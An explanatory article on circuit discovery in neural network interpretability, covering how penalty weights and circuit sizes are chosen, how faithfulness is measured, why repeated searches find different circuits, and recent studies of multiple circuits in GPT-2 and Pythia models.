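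They also propose measuring the area with circuit size on a logarithmic axis. On an axis from 0.1% to 100%, sizes between 0.1% and 1% then count as much as sizes between 10% and 100%. For verb agreement in Qwen 3 1.7B, CPR and CMD both gave the better score to a ranking whose circuits matched the model only at large sizes and then overshot it, while the new measure gave the better score to one that succeeded with few components. Each team tested its own method on its own selection of models, so these results don't give a single ranking of methods for 2026.

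Missing edges can be identified in models with known circuits, but not from the benchmark's scores. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested CircuitLasso, a method with an L1 penalty, on 16 such cases. On average, CircuitLasso added 0.44 wrong edges per case and missed 1.90 right ones, so about 81% of its errors were omissions. EAP-IG added 0.54 and missed 1.65. The penalty thus led to slightly fewer wrong edges but slightly more omissions. The paper describes wrong edges as the more serious problem in practice, but a missed edge may matter more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour.

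### Choosing the penalty weight or the size

In the end a researcher usually has to pick one set. Four common rules give different answers in the three-group example:

| Rule | Units kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed size of 20 | 20 | 0.956 |
| The smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 | 12 | 0.905 |
| A bend in the curve | 5 or 15 | 0.80 or 0.95 |
| The highest faithfulness on held-out data | 55 | 1.00 |

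A fixed size makes behaviours easy to compare but hides how many units each one needs. In GAN Dissection, tables and chairs survived the removal of 20 units, perhaps because they depend on more units than that. A fixed size can also make a method look worse than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG at the size of the ACDC circuits. In the four larger models it tested, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, against 79 to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be comparably faithful.

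**A fixed faithfulness target** lets the size vary, but it doesn't show what the set misses. If each unit handles its own inputs, the set of 12 fails completely on 9.5% of them. The target may also be easier to meet than it looks. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) count a circuit as sufficient if its accuracy is more than 0.9 times the model's. If the model is right 55% of the time on a task with two possible answers, a circuit that guesses at random passes, because its accuracy is 50/55 ≈ 0.91 times the model's.

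A set can meet a minimum faithfulness and still overshoot 1. Zhang and colleagues chose their Edge Pruning circuits by a minimum faithfulness of 0.85 with replacement activations from another sentence, but the same circuits scored 1.486 when the replacements were averages. Faithfulness also doesn't always rise steadily as the set grows. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) selected features by a threshold on their effects and obtained a faithfulness of 3.48 for one type of sentence in Pythia-70M. Lowering the threshold to add features brought the scores towards 1, but not at every step. A set that just meets a target can therefore miss it again after gaining a few units.

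**A bend in the curve**, after which each additional unit adds much less, is one place to stop adding units. The three-group example has two bends. After 5 units, the gain per unit falls from 0.16 to 0.015, a factor of about 11. After 15 units, it falls to 0.00125, a factor of 12. The second drop is slightly larger as a ratio, but the first is much easier to see on a graph with linear axes, so the choice of bend depends partly on the scale of the axes. Stopping at either bend leaves out the long flat part of the curve, where many weak units, or units for rare inputs, can together account for a substantial share of the behaviour.

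Held-out data work well for choosing λ in ordinary prediction, because a model with too many variables fits chance patterns and does worse on new examples. But the full generative model reproduces its own output perfectly on any data, so held-out faithfulness alone never gives a reason to prefer a smaller set. It is more useful for choosing between methods at the same set size, or for checking that a set still meets its target on new inputs.

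Such checks need enough data. For multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B, the combination of methods that Nikankin and colleagues chose improved CMD from 0.123 to 0.105 on the validation set. On the public test set, it scored 0.091, slightly worse than the greedy method's 0.088. Each set has only 50 questions. More questions from the same templates would reduce the noise but could still miss a shortcut, like the one in the pruned circuits that failed when both people in the sentence had the same gender.

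Uddin and colleagues also warn that it is circular to validate a circuit with the same ablation used to find it. In the Tracr example, a search that replaces activations with those from other inputs leaves out the edge that carries the letters' positions. That circuit would still get a perfect score every time if it were tested on new inputs with the same kind of replacement.

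## Why repeated searches find different small sets

Running the same penalised search twice often gives two different lists of units, even when both lists pass the usual tests. A search may have stopped at a local optimum, a set that small changes can't improve although a better one exists. The data or settings may have changed between runs, so the two searches solved different problems. The model may also contain several sets that work equally well.

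Suppose a behaviour needs either unit C alone or units A and B together, and every unit kept adds 0.1 to the loss. The set {C} then has a total loss of 0.1, and {A, B} has 0.2. A search that has reached {A, B} can't improve it by adding or dropping one unit, so it may stop there, whereas a better search would find {C}. But if C works only in sentences that mention the man first, two runs on different sentences could find different sets, each the best for its own data. And if another unit, D, duplicates C, {C} and {D} tie at 0.1, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

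Scoring both sets on the same data with the same replacement values is a useful first check. If one total is clearly lower, at least one run missed a better solution. Equal totals are consistent with a real tie, but both runs may have missed a better set.

### When a penalty makes the answer unique

A sparsity penalty doesn't always single out one explanation, because two sets of units can be equally small. The best mask is guaranteed to be unique if the whole objective, loss plus penalty, is strictly convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two different masks is always lower than the average of its values at those masks. Two different masks then can't both be best, because the mask halfway between them would be better than either.

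In the earlier regression example with duplicate units, squared L2 and the elastic net gave a single answer because they make the objective strictly convex. L1 doesn't, so different splits of the weight tied. Under L0 the objective isn't even convex. With λ = 0.02, the weights (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) both have a total loss of 0.02, but the mask halfway between them has 0.04. (L1 does give a unique answer in regression when no unit's activations are a weighted sum of the others', because the squared error is then strictly convex by itself.)

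If two units are exact duplicates, any penalty that keeps only one of them leaves more than one best mask. Swapping the two units' weights doesn't change the objective, so a unique best mask would have to give both the same weight.

In a deep network, even a strictly convex penalty isn't enough. Suppose either of two units can produce a behaviour, and their mask values are a and b. Let the objective be

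(1 − a)(1 − b) + λ(a² + b²).

With λ = 0.1, keeping either unit alone gives a total of 0.1, while setting both to 0.5 gives 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. There are two best masks because the loss is not convex and the penalty is too weak to make the objective convex. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the objective is strictly convex and has only one best mask. At λ = 0.6, that mask sets both units to about 0.45, so it does not clearly select either one, and its loss on the behaviour is about 0.30.

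Real networks contain many such interactions across layers, and hard concrete gates and step functions add more curves and jumps. If every mask value must be exactly 0 or 1, the convexity argument doesn't apply, because the point halfway between two masks isn't an allowed mask.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest set

A better search could remove disagreements due to local optima, but no fast search can solve every case unless P = NP. Adolfi and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit of at most k units reproduces an MLP's output on one input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Here, checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the circuit and one of the network.

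Even checking that a circuit matches the network on every input can be hard, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) classifies a related problem, where the sets contain input features instead of internal units. Checking that a set of input values fixes an MLP's output is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that no counterexample exists. Finding a smallest such set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete, because it combines a search over sets with a check of every combination of the remaining inputs.

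A quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one member is indispensable, is a weaker goal that is easy to reach. Adolfi and colleagues find one with a binary search. They put the units in any order and remove them from the front. The full network passes the test and the empty one fails, so at some point removing one more unit turns a pass into a fail. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Testing every edge once takes 32,491 tests, and repeating such passes until no single edge can be removed could take on the order of a billion. However, the binary search guarantees only that one edge is needed, and the rest of the circuit may be unnecessary.

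### A method with guarantees and its conditions

Hadad and colleagues prove stronger results when the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a passing set never makes it fail. Under this condition, a single pass of removals produces a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search kept unit i because the current set failed without it. Later sets are subsets of that set, so by monotonicity they also fail without i. Removing any group that includes i must also make them fail, because otherwise adding back the rest of the group would turn a passing set into a failing one.

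Ordinary tests of faithfulness aren't monotonic, meaning that adding a unit to a circuit that passes can make it fail. In the toy network with six nodes, node 1 is faithful alone but not together with node 2. Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity with a much stricter test. The circuit must stay within a set tolerance of the model for every input in a continuous region, while the units outside the circuit take any combination of the values they could have on inputs from a region at least as large. A unit added to the circuit then takes its real value, which the test already allowed, so the larger circuit also passes.

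A program that proves facts about neural networks can check these conditions. On four small image models, only about 10 to 47% of circuits found by testing sampled inputs stayed faithful over the whole input region. Circuits found with proofs always did, and were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 in the CIFAR-10 model. But the proofs for that model took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling. Such programs don't yet work on state-of-the-art models.

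Hadad and colleagues also give a way to find a smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of units whose removal breaks every circuit, so each faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. With a monotonic test, the smallest set that does so is a smallest circuit. If a behaviour needs C alone or A and B together, the smallest blocking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. C is in both, so C alone is the smallest circuit. If C and D are duplicates that each suffice, the only smallest blocking set is {C, D}, so C and D are each a smallest circuit, and proving that one is smallest does not prove that it is the only one.

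### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, published in May 2026, tests whether a language model contains several circuits for one task by penalising a new circuit for resembling an earlier one. It uses DiscoGP on the edges of GPT-2 small, with every edge outside the circuit set to zero. After finding a first set of edges R, it searches again with the extra loss

(λ_o / number of edges) × sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R,

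where σ(l_e) is edge e's current probability of being kept. An edge from the first circuit is therefore more expensive than a new one. The method is called Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion, a "sheaf" being a circuit that works on its own.

On the two-name task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both 100% accurate. Of the 2,351 edges in at least one of the circuits, 96 were in both, an intersection over union (IoU) of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the paper describes it as close to chance. Across nine sets of test sentences, the paired circuits had IoUs between 4.1% and 11.0% and accuracies of at least 91.3%.

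The paper also repeated the search 20 times with and without the overlap penalty. For the two-name task, the results were:

| Measure | New random seeds only | With overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of a pair of circuits | 18.5% | 4.1% |
| Average number of edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |

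An IoU of 18.5% means that two circuits of average size share about 310 edges, roughly ten times as many as random sets would. Ordinary runs therefore select some edges much more often than others, and overlap is much lower only when the search is made to avoid those edges. Counting only the edges common to all 20 runs exaggerates the disagreement, because an edge that appears in 90% of runs has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

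Other methods' results varied for different reasons. ACDC returned different circuits when only the order of the heads within each layer changed, which can happen when a search makes removals one at a time and cannot undo them. Attribution patching chose different edges when only the names in the sentences changed. Edge Pruning's least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 0.34 when the loss compared predictions over the whole vocabulary, but 0.064 when it rewarded only the right answer. More sets satisfy a less demanding loss, so some of the variety comes from how the researcher defines the behaviour.

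### How independent are the circuits?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that a behaviour doesn't have one privileged circuit, and that the alternatives are all active in normal operation rather than serving as backups. The accuracies support the first claim better than the second. Removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46.2%, about chance, although about 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the remaining edges interfere. DiscoGP's completeness term also rewards finding a circuit whose removal makes the model fail, and training a mask can produce a circuit the model doesn't normally use.

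The paper looked for a common core by intersecting the circuits and testing ever smaller sets. It found a three-edge path that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of one head in layer 10, then to the output. This path alone got 86.7% of the names right. Cutting any one of its edges in the full model left accuracy above 99%, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. In a simple chain, cutting one edge would do the same damage as cutting all three, so these edges must also matter in other ways.

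With all three edges banned, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the mixed task, but it did find accurate circuits after the sentences were split by the order of the names. No single edge is indispensable, but removing all three nearly rules out an accurate circuit for the mixed task. The task seemed to involve one behaviour but partly involved two, which affects which circuits count as alternatives.

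The paper also argues mathematically that there are so many sets of edges that some sets with little overlap must have almost the same effect on the output. The proof assumes that effects add up linearly, leaves out normalisation layers, and counts one edge for each head or MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small. That gives fewer than 10⁴⁷ sets. If each test sentence yields one number with ten distinguishable levels, 47 sentences allow 10⁴⁷ different outcomes, so counting alone no longer guarantees that two sets match. A finer graph raises this limit on the number of sentences. But the counting shows only that two sets have almost the same effect as each other, and the paper assumes that this effect also matches the model's.

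### Do different edges mean different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, tests whether circuits with different edges do the same computation. It uses a copying task in which each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target. Each prompt draws its words from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a control mixture. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of words for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

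Circuits for the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits for different bands. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band that supplied the edges and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred.

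| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Benefit that transferred | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% | 14% |

The last column is relative to the full circuit. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions can't do the task, but the edges found in at least three perform almost as well as a full circuit. The same was true of every model except the smallest, whose low accuracy made the estimate unstable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports only the strict intersection of its 20 circuits, so it doesn't show whether the edges shared by a majority of them could do the task.

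New samples from the same band also produced different circuits with similar abilities. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own. Another test replaced the model's activations at the last word with those from a prompt in a different band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, as it did when both prompts came from the same band. This shows that the model represents rare and common words in compatible ways, but it doesn't by itself show that two circuits compute alike.

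These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, with the first token of the prompt determining whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The average IoU was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

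The circuits aren't completely interchangeable, though. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. A smaller study of verb agreement also found that circuits transferred broadly, but the asymmetry was mostly reversed.

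Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. This raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.22 to 0.85, because it restored edges that ACDC had removed. Researchers who test circuits this way could therefore miss differences between the edge lists.

The two papers are compatible. The copying circuits came from ordinary searches, and even in the largest model their average IoU was at least 0.366, far above the 4.1% produced with the overlap penalty. Nobody has reported whether two circuits as different as the name circuits use interchangeable internal signals. Until someone tests this, we can conclude from edge lists that a search has several solutions, but we can't tell whether the model has more than one mechanism.

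### Can the tests identify one explanation?

An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate fits the available evidence. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recounts that they trained MLPs on Boolean functions and tried two strategies. They either found a circuit and then worked out what it computes, or proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network.

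Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the function with no errors, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Because Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidates, a poor search can't explain this result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that the circuits Méloux and colleagues studied differ from those in transformers, so the numbers don't carry over directly to language models.

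When repeated searches find different circuits, someone who wants to predict or change the model's behaviour can use any circuit that does so reliably. Claiming to have found the algorithm the model uses also requires ruling out the other candidates, which takes further tests of the internal signals.

### Reporting more than one run

Researchers can find out why searches disagree by changing one thing at a time: first the random seed with the same data, then the data with the same settings, then λ or the replacement value. For each kind of change, they can report every set's size and score, its score on the other runs' data, and the overlap between sets. It also helps to run a search that penalises overlap, because changing only the seed in GPT-2 produced circuits that looked more alike than they had to be.

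The overlap between two sets should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of s units out of n share s²/n units on average, so two random lists of 20 units out of 512 would share fewer than one. If two lists of this size share 12 units, their IoU is 12/28 ≈ 0.43, which can look low although each list contains most of the other. The IoU of large sets can look high because they overlap substantially by chance. The two name circuits from GPT-2 contain 68% and 73% of all nodes, so their node IoU of 64% is only moderately above the 54% expected by chance.

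Reporting how often each unit recurs is also informative, as De Cao and colleagues did over 25 runs. Keeping the edges that most runs select can give a more stable circuit, and in the copying study it raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But if each run picks one of two duplicate units at random, each appears in about half the runs, and a majority vote may drop both. The resulting set therefore needs its own faithfulness test. Reporting which units appear together also helps, because two units that each appear in half the runs but never in the same one are probably substitutes.
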